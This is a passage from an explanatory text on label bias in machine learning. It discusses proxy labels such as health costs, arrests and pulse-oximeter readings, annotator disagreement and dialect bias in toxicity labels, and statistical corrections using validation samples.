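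By that label, the algorithm treated the two groups about equally. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

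Black patients could be sicker than white patients with the same costs because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

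To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

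| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did fairly well on the outcomes it was not trained to predict, so ordinary accuracy figures did little to show that the choice of label mattered, even though it nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The increase is smaller than in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them from earlier records.

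Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2 per cent.

Cost was a defensible label because insurers record it carefully, one aim of the programme was to save money, and an actuarial society had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, without any change to the inputs or the training method.

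### When a proxy counts as biased

Obermeyer and colleagues also released a synthetic copy of their data, which imitates the original without exposing patients' records. Other researchers have since used it to study proxy labels more generally. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define bias by asking whether a person's group still affects the proxy once the true outcome is known. If the proxy is a consequence of the target quantity, as spending is of illness, it is unbiased when

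P(proxy | target, group) = P(proxy | target)

A proxy can contain a lot of random error and still be unbiased, as long as that error is the same for each group. Return visits on the home-repair platform are biased because the probability that a faulty repair leads to a return visit is 0.8 for homeowners and 0.4 for tenants.

Other proxies are causes of the target quantity. For example, the platform might record whether a plumber pressure-tested the pipes, because testing makes a lasting repair more likely. The condition is then reversed, so people or jobs with the same proxy value must have the same chance of the true outcome. Pressure tests would be a biased proxy if tested pipes leaked more often in old buildings than in new ones.

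When a label is a biased proxy, an attempt to make a model fairer can make it less fair. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict spending from the synthetic data without using race. It overestimated Black patients' costs relative to white patients', so white patients cost more at the same score. Adding race as an input made spending roughly equal at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The model now gave Black patients lower scores, so they had to be even sicker to reach the same score.

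The researchers could detect this only because they had a second proxy, the number of chronic conditions, which they assumed was unbiased. That assumption is open to doubt, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the recorded one. Random error in the second proxy can also hide a gap, so finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one. In the researchers' simulations, a biased model's unfairness was harder to see with a noisy unbiased proxy than with a more precise one.

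### Arrests for offending

American courts use risk-assessment tools in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. A judge wants to know whether someone will commit another offence, but the tools usually predict whether the police will arrest that person again. Someone who reoffends without being caught gets the same label as someone who doesn't reoffend.

How often offences lead to arrest depends on where the police are. They discover many drug and traffic offences by looking for them, so more patrols produce more arrests for the same behaviour. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two studies that measured behaviour separately from police records. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest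 rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. A later study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets still differed between neighbourhoods after allowing for how fast people drove.

Arrests for violent crime seem to be a better label. Victims often report violent crime, and officers have less freedom to ignore it. The racial mix of offenders described by victims in surveys has also roughly matched that of the people arrested. Some researchers have therefore treated these arrests as an almost unbiased measure of violent offending.

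In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) compared arrest rates for Black and white offenders in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, whereas the usual concern about drug arrests is that police arrest Black offenders at higher rates.

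Most of this difference arose because police forces whose cases involved a larger share of Black offenders made arrests less often. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may devote fewer resources to less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of race statistically, its direction depended on which crimes they examined, so no single correction would fit all violent offences.

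Even if Black and white offenders were arrested at equal rates, arrest would still be a poor label for some purposes, because the rates also varied widely by place and type of offence. A tool trained on arrests could severely underestimate reoffending by groups such as sex offenders, whose crimes less often lead to arrest. The study covers only incidents that the police knew about, so the true chance of arrest is probably lower than its figures.

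Fogliato and colleagues call the problem sampling bias, because arrests are an unrepresentative sample of offences. Here it counts as measurement bias when the training examples are people, because everyone released from custody is in the data but some have the wrong label.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Model builders often include every available input, expecting useful ones to improve the predictions and useless ones to do little harm. This works when the labels are correct or contain only independent random error, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that it can fail when the label is a proxy.

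Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit an average of four offences a year, and individual rates vary in the same way in both. (The numbers below assume that these rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 2, and that offences occur at random around each person's own rate.) The police make an arrest for half of the offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. We then compare two people, one from each neighbourhood, who were each arrested exactly once last year.

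| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 50% | 25% |
| Arrests last year | 1 | 1 |
| Expected offences next year | 3 | 4 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.5 | 1 |

One arrest is weaker evidence of frequent offending in a neighbourhood where the police catch a larger share of offenders. A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives the same score to two people with one arrest each, even if they live in neighbourhoods with different catch rates. Adding the neighbourhood improves the model's predictions of arrests, but the model then gives a higher score to the person from the neighbourhood with the higher catch rate, who is expected to commit fewer offences.

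In general, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* the input that the builders are thinking of adding. Among people with the same *X*, the covariance of *Z* with *Y* shows whether *Z* tends to rise or fall with the true outcome, and the covariance with *Y′* shows the same for the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out *Z* gives a smaller average squared error on the true outcome if

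average of Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and average of Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs

The proof assumes that the larger model's prediction changes linearly with *Z*. The builders can calculate the covariance with the proxy from their data, but they normally need an assumption about the covariance with the true outcome because they have not observed that outcome.

The researchers illustrated the difficulty with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those inputs plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The data included later arrests but not later offences, so the researchers simulated the offences under different assumptions. The model with fewer inputs predicted them better if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record, while the other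 model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The better choice of inputs therefore depends on which assumption is true, which the experiment can't determine.

Their health example is stronger evidence because it includes a measure of later illness. They used the synthetic hospital data to train two models to predict future costs. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic data such as race, and the other had 128 inputs about current health. For any number of places in the programme, the model based on current health enrolled more Black patients and more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Past costs help to predict future costs partly because some people consistently get less care than they need.

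### Oxygen readings

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of the light the tissue absorbs. Melanin also absorbs some of the light, and the devices tend to read too high in people with darker skin. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that the first reports of this appeared nearly 40 years ago. Unlike a medical bill, the reading is supposed to measure its target directly, so people building AI systems can easily forget that it is a proxy.

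Suppose a hospital labels any reading below 90 per cent "low oxygen", and its oximeters read 2 points too high for patients with dark skin. One of these patients, with a true level of 89, gets a reading of 91 and the label "normal". A model trained on such labels learns not to raise an alarm for patients like her.

Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, trained a model to forecast low blood oxygen from oximeter data alone. It was more accurate than anaesthetists who could see all the data recorded in a modern operating room. If a patient's sensor reads too high, both the model's inputs and the outcomes it learns from would overstate the patient's blood oxygen.

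*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates blood oxygen from breathing, with oximeter readings as its labels. Those readings were higher on average for Black people than for white people, while the model's estimates for the two groups were closer. The researchers say the model corrects or reduces the oximeter's bias. However, a model that cannot detect skin colour may learn the average error across all patients, which would spread the error more evenly without removing it.

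Biased readings can also affect diagnoses, which may later serve as labels for other models. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly in their sleep. Clinics often count a breathing disturbance towards the severity score only if the oximeter shows a 4 per cent drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports an analysis of two large groups of participants by researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital network. Among disturbances detected from airflow, the share that also met the oxygen rule was 21 per cent lower for Black than for white participants in one group and 20 per cent lower in the other.

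Scoring severity by changes in heart rate produced no comparable gap. Among Black participants, the heart-rate score was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, but the oxygen scores had no significant association with these outcomes. This suggests that the oxygen rule misses disturbances that matter, but it doesn't prove that the sensor is the whole cause. A sensor that always read 2 points too high would still record a drop from 96 to 92 as 4 points, because the error would cancel out. The error hides part of the drop only if it grows as oxygen falls.

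*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) compared the 4 per cent rule with a looser one that accepts a 3 per cent drop or a brief arousal in brain activity. In that comparison, race did not affect how much the choice of rule mattered. This is compatible with the newer result because both rules use the oximeter, so comparing them could miss an error they share. Medicare (the US public insurer for older people) and many other insurers use only the 4 per cent rule.

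US regulation of pulse oximeters is still unsettled. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which would update recommendations from 2013. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to test their devices on more people and across a wider range of skin tones. The FDA also said it would generally review new labelling within 30 days if a manufacturer showed that an existing device performed comparably across skin tones. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the draft does not cover "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

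Public comments on the FDA's draft pulse oximeter guidance closed in March 2025. Van Alstin reported in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* that the FDA expected to finish the guidance that year, but the FDA's website still marked it as a draft in April 2026. Even a final version would not be legally binding.

In July 2026 the FDA cleared a new reusable Philips sensor. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the sensor has an error of 1.6 per cent across diverse skin tones. This is a root-mean-square figure, which combines systematic and random error, so it does not show on its own whether readings are too high for one group. Better sensors also do not correct the old readings in hospital databases, which will remain in training data for years.

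### Several faults in one label

Spending, arrests and oxygen readings all illustrate measurement bias. A single label can also have other faults, especially when an earlier decision changed the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, uses causal diagrams to distinguish these faults. In the diagrams, one arrow runs from the true outcome to the recorded proxy, and others run from the decision to both.

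Suppose the home-repair platform wants to predict which wiring jobs would be left faulty if no supervisor checked them. Its records cover 1,000 jobs, of which 300 would have been left faulty. A supervisor checked the 500 that looked riskiest and had any faults repaired immediately, without recording them. Among the other 500, customers noticed one in three faults and booked return visits.

| | Supervisor checked | Nobody checked |
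|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 500 | 500 |
| Faulty without a check | 240 (48%) | 60 (12%) |
| Faulty when the job ended | 0 | 60 (12%) |
| Return visits | 0 | 20 (4%) |

A model trained on return visits would learn that the riskiest jobs are the safest. Of the 280 faults missing from the return-visit data, 40 are missing because of measurement error (customers missed them) and 240 because of the *intervention effect* (the effect of the supervisor's check). The platform also has selective labels, because it never sees how a checked job would have turned out without the check.

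Correcting one of these problems leaves the others. If the engineers knew that customers report a third of faults, they could multiply the return visits by three, but this would give 60 faults instead of 300. They could train the model only on unchecked jobs, but these exclude the riskiest half. If the supervisor had also relied on something missing from the database, such as a worried phone call from the customer, unchecked jobs would be safer than checked ones even when their records looked identical, a problem statisticians call confounding. Guerdan and colleagues point out that intervention effects, selective labels and confounding do not arise when the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when a person labels an existing photograph.

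An intervention can make a label misleading even if every record is accurate, because it changes the outcome being recorded. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, recounts a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. One model learned that having asthma lowered the risk of death. The deaths were correctly counted, but doctors had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home.

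The doctors needed to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls the mismatch between this target and the recorded outcomes *target specification bias*. More careful record-keeping cannot remove it, because the patients did not all receive the same care.

### Telling usable proxies from harmful ones

A defender of proxy labels can reply that every label is a proxy. Even the inspector's verdict on a tap a month after the repair is only a proxy for whether the repair will last. Guerdan and colleagues similarly argue that every predictive model contains a *measurement model*, an assumption about how the recorded label relates to the target quantity. Builders who train directly on medical costs assume, perhaps without noticing, that cost and need are the same.

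Whether a proxy label is usable depends on the decision it will inform. For an insurer setting next year's budget, spending is the quantity to predict. Return visits are a reasonable label for comparing two plumbers who both work for homeowners, because missing reports affect both about equally. The same label becomes harmful when a platform compares one of them with a plumber who works for tenants.

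Guerdan and colleagues recommend the *oracle test*, a thought experiment that can expose a harmful proxy before anyone trains a model. The builders imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still be wrong. A model that predicted costs perfectly would still give lower scores to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, and one that predicted arrests perfectly would still depend on where the police patrol.

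Builders can also test a model against outcomes other than its label, which Guerdan and colleagues call *outcome cross-validation*. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they checked a cost-prediction model against patients' chronic conditions. Good results on several proxies are reassuring only if those proxies have different weaknesses. A sick person who rarely sees a doctor may have both low medical bills and few recorded diagnoses, so a model could do well on both measures and still overlook that person. Blood tests on a random sample of people, including those who had not sought care, would be a stronger check.

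## When annotators disagree: error or difference of view

The idea of measurement bias needs a true value to compare labels with. Illness has one, even if health spending is a poor substitute for it. Labels such as "offensive" or "the better answer" are a problem because they have no comparable fact behind them, or none that everyone accepts. Suppose the home-repair platform wants to remove offensive reviews and shows a sarcastic one to five annotators, and three call it offensive but two don't. An inspector could settle a dispute about a washer, but no inspection of the review could show whether the two annotators made a mistake.

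On one view, every item has a single correct label, so anyone who gives a different one has made an error. On the opposing view, several labels can be defensible, so keeping only the majority's choice discards information. For example, suppose each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of answering "offensive". Most of a panel of three will then say "offensive" 65 per cent of the time, and most of a panel of 101 will do so 98 per cent of the time. The larger panel removes nearly all the error if "offensive" is correct, but if 40 per cent of readers reasonably disagree, their view almost disappears from the majority labels.

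### Mistakes and lasting disagreements

The best evidence that a disagreement is an error is an annotator rejecting their own answer. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences and give a reason for each label. The task, *natural language inference*, is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. At least a month later, the annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons, without names, and judged which made sense. On 188 of the 500 pairs, at least one annotator rejected one of their own answers.

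In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the second sentence could be true or false, because the text gives no maximum price. Another answered "true" and the fourth "false", but both later changed their minds, so treating all four answers as legitimate views would have preserved two mistakes.

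Disagreement can also grow because annotators become less careful. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels for political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Throughout the project, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, probably because indirect criticism can read like a statement of fact. In the later batches, they confused all the labels with one another more often, which suggests their work had deteriorated.

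But removing mistakes does not remove all disagreement. After the annotators in *VariErr NLI* withdrew the labels they no longer believed, each pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels. The average was 1.28 even when the researchers counted only answers that most of the other annotators accepted. These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the pairs came from a collection of items chosen because annotators had disagreed on them before. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also cite research that collected 100 labels per item and still found disagreement on most items.

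People who compare chatbot answers often disagree for reasons of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets in which several annotators had compared each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause.

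| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

For example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was a 356-word list of considerations, and the other was a 53-word statement that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and the user didn't specify how much detail they wanted.

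Developers commonly train a reward model on the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's choice weakened the models' preferences overall, but the models still did not distinguish disagreement from agreement. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer distinguished them better.

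Even a reward model that has learned the split accurately does not guarantee varied answers. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a 60 per cent preference for long answers could raise their share from 50 to 98 per cent at β = 10.

### A model of four sources of disagreement

Since mistakes and differences of view can occur in the same data, Chew and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much each contributes. They add differences of interpretation to the three parts of label error described earlier. What annotator *i* believes to be the right label for item *j* is

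μ*ᵢⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*

where μ*ⱼ* (mu) is the interpretation people share and δ*ᵢⱼ* (delta) is this annotator's consistent departure from it. If δ is zero for everyone, the item has one correct label. The label an annotator actually records also depends on

- β*ⱼ*, the difficulty of the item
- ρ*ᵢ*, the annotator's stable tendencies, such as a habit of missing sarcasm
- σ*ᵢⱼₜ* (sigma), a passing lapse on occasion *t*, such as one caused by tiredness.

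When two annotators label the sarcastic review "not offensive", one may have missed the sarcasm, which is an error (ρ), while the other noticed it and thought it harmless, which is a difference of view (δ). Their labels are identical, so the employer has to ask for their reasons or show them the review again to tell the error from the difference of view.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on the 500 sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*, using two definitions of error. Under one, a label was wrong if it differed from the consensus, meaning the label whose reasons received the most approval. Under the other, a label was wrong if its annotator later rejected it.

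| | Compared with the consensus | Compared with the annotator's own later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to other items | 9.05 | 0.68 |
| Variation between annotators (standard deviation of the log-odds) | 0.30 | 1.19 |

The researchers estimate that the ninefold increase in odds corresponds to a rise in a typical annotator's chance of differing from the consensus, from about 6 per cent on other items to about 35 per cent on ambiguous ones. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items. Differences between annotators were also larger when error was measured by whether they rejected their own answers. An annotator one standard deviation above average had 3.3 times the average odds of error on that measure, compared with 1.35 times when error meant differing from the consensus.

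Chew and colleagues conclude that several defensible interpretations describe these data better than a single truth. They also found that certain annotators were consistently more likely to accept each other's reasons. A shared interpretation would explain this, but they note that a shared bad shortcut could too, such as judging by how many words the two sentences have in common.

The ninefold figure partly results from how the researchers defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. At least one of those labels must differ from the consensus, so every ambiguous item contains an "error" by definition. The estimate of variation between annotators rests on only four people, and one who readily admitted mistakes could account for much of it. The estimate also measures how often people changed their minds, not how often they held different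 views, so someone who misread a sentence twice would count as correct.

### Guidelines that impose one view or invite many

Developers can decide which kind of label they need before annotation starts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under *prescriptive* guidelines, annotators apply one stated view, whatever they think of it themselves. Under *descriptive* guidelines, they give their own opinions.

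The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 tweets. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) |
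|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group disagreed about as much as the people who gave their own opinions, so a short definition did little to make annotators agree. Röttger and colleagues argue that the labels in many data sets likewise neither follow one policy consistently nor represent a known range of opinion.

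Prescriptive labels suit a platform that has to enforce a policy. When annotators disagree, managers know that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and outsiders can read the policy and challenge it. But a policy is difficult to write. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages, and even long guidelines leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement. The people who write a policy can also ignore minority views.

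Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know how opinions differ, or a company that wants to know how many users would accept a decision. Collecting them requires choosing clearly whose opinions to include and asking dozens or hundreds of people about each item. Mistakes are also hard to find, because an unusual answer may be a sincere opinion. Some researchers look for a compromise between one label per item and hundreds. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), for example, groups annotators who tend to agree with one another.

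### Asking for facts or for a judgement

Even with a clear policy, a platform has to decide whether to ask annotators if a review contains certain features, such as obscene language, or if it breaks the rule against them. In all four settings of the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues described earlier, asking about features produced harsher labels and models than asking for direct judgements.

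The question annotators are asked can affect a model's accuracy more than the model's size does. For online comments, training a small language model on direct judgements instead of feature reports improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while keeping the feature reports and switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1 per cent.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people may regard a false accusation as worse than a missed violation. If it is *C* times as bad, they should find a violation only when its probability exceeds

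*C* / (*C* + 1)

The threshold is 50 per cent when *C* = 1 and 67 per cent when *C* = 2. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that a dog counts as "large" would therefore report a large dog, but would not find that its owner had broken a rule against large dogs. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Prescriptive guidelines may not remove this difference. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as factual, because asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is different from asking whether it breaks a platform's policy. Annotators could therefore agree closely about the criteria, and a model trained on their labels could still be harsher than the platform's own moderators.

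### Dialect and toxicity labels

Labels for offensive language can also depend on what annotators know about the speaker. African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects used by many Black Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, using software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

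The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in "white-aligned" English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for AAE, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. These figures imply that annotators had labelled at least 87 per cent of the AAE test tweets offensive, which left few that the classifier could wrongly flag. On a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, it flagged those by African American authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often as those by white authors.

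Some of the correlation could come from sampling bias, because the creators of the first collection had searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database. Sap and colleagues also assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Their experiment on annotators avoids both problems by comparing labels for the same tweets. They collected five labels per tweet for 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, using different annotators for each condition. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

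| Information given to annotators | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the number of tweets that annotators thought could offend someone, but only information about race significantly changed whether they were offended themselves. The tweets were the same, so the change came from the annotators. The lower figures are not necessarily right, since some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

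Later research found the same pattern. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five classifiers tended to label tweets in AAE as abusive more often than tweets in standard American English. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a public toxicity model on 10,000 samples of each dialect. The model gave the AAE samples an average toxicity score of 0.28 and the standard English samples 0.15, though the samples may also have differed in content.

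Hiring more Black annotators may not solve the problem. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, politically conservative annotators tended to rate AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than other annotators did. The associations were modest, but they suggest that balancing annotators only by race could still produce labels skewed by the annotators' politics.

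### When annotators agree and the people affected do not

Suppose a customer writes an admiring review in African American English (AAE) that includes a reclaimed slur, an insult that some members of the group it targets now use among themselves. Five annotators who don't speak the dialect all label the review offensive, though most speakers would read it as praise. A majority vote gives "offensive", and so does keeping all five labels, because none of the annotators disagreed. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they share the same flawed assumption.

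Someone who believes in a single correct label can say that all five annotators are wrong, but needs a standard other than agreement to show it. If several labels can be legitimate, the objection is instead that the panel omitted a legitimate view, which raises the question of whose views count. A panel that represents the whole population may not help. Suppose the dialect's speakers are a tenth of the population, and 20 per cent of them would find the review offensive, compared with 70 per cent of other people. Then 65 per cent of a representative panel would still call it offensive.

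Counting every view equally also has a drawback. In the study of 641 people, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. A developer who treats all disagreement as legitimate would have to keep these ratings too.

An alternative is to define the correct label as the one members of the targeted group would give. Outsiders' labels then have measurement bias if they consistently differ from members' labels. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected three ratings from members and three from outsiders for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Outsiders tended to rate posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more harmful than members did, but posts about Asian people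 as less harmful. Making every label more lenient would therefore correct some errors and worsen others. The posts were computer-generated and the annotators all lived in the United States, so the rates may differ for real posts or in other countries.

Members of a group also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to label tweets containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed, with 100 texts for each of three slurs. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.06 to 0.21. The participants came from networks of AI researchers and received no training, so other members might agree more or less. But the result is a reason to record the share of members who would report a post, instead of a single verdict for the whole group. Estimating that share takes more people than most projects hire. With six randomly chosen members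 per post, an estimate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

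## Finding and correcting measurement bias

In the earlier example of two groups of workers, the platform recorded 86 per cent of group A's jobs as good and 78 per cent of group B's, although both groups did equally good work. The platform could have the same records if customers treated both groups alike but group B did worse work. Suppose customers record 95 per cent of good jobs and half of bad jobs as good for both groups, and group B does only 62 per cent of its jobs well. The recorded share for group B is then 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.5, which is again 78 per cent.

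Even unlimited ratings of this kind would fit both explanations equally well, so they could not determine the true share. Statisticians call such a quantity *not identifiable* from the data. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) concludes that nobody can establish label bias "on the basis of data alone", because the data do not contain the target quantity.

Every correction therefore adds information from outside the labels. This information may come from an inspector, from more labellers or from knowledge of how the errors arise. Methods that rely on fewer assumptions generally need more new data.

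### Inspecting a sample of the jobs

The platform could send an inspector to a random selection of rated jobs and compare the verdicts with the ratings. This *validation sample* gives two rates: *r*, the share of good jobs that customers record as good, and *f*, the share of bad jobs that they record as good. As in the earlier formula for η̃, the recorded share of good work is *r* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share). Solving for the true share gives

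true share = (recorded share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In case (b), where customers recorded 88 per cent of jobs as good, it gives (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.80, the correct answer. If the engineers assumed that *f* was 0.50, they would get (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.84.

If the engineers know only that *f* is between 0.50 and 0.60, the true share is between 80 and 84 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes limits like these in its estimates when a language model supplies the labels.

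Small validation samples make the correction imprecise. Suppose the inspector visits 500 random jobs and finds 400 good and 100 bad. The estimate of *f* rests on only 100 jobs, and dividing by *r* − *f* = 0.35 magnifies every error almost threefold. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected share runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. The inspector's count alone gives a narrower interval, about 76 to 84 per cent. The correction is more useful when the platform can reuse the estimated error rates for later months or other districts, provided that customers there make errors at the same rates.

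*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fair algorithms often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. Where correct answers are available for comparison, it recommends *signal detection theory*, a method from psychology that measures separately how well labellers distinguish between cases and how strict they are. For example, one group of customers might record 95 per cent of good jobs and 60 per cent of bad jobs as good, while another records 85 and 36 per cent. By the theory's standard measure, both groups are equally able to tell good jobs from bad, but the second is stricter. Clearer instructions about what deserves a good rating might bring the two groups' ratings closer together, but would not help either group detect faults hidden behind a wall.

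### When errors vary with exposure

Correcting with one pair of error rates assumes that the inspected jobs have the same error rates as the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this assumption can fail at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Pinterest estimates what share of all views go to posts that break a given policy. A language model labels a daily random sample of posts, which the engineers weight by views. Here *r* is the share of violations the model detects, and *f* is the share of acceptable posts it wrongly flags.

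Suppose a tenth of the acceptable posts are popular and attract 90 per cent of the views of acceptable posts. The model wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of popular posts but only 0.1 per cent of the others, perhaps because popular posts are harder to judge. If violations account for 1 per cent of views and the model detects 90 per cent of them, the calculation is:

| | False-positive rate | Estimated share of views |
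|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 1.36% |
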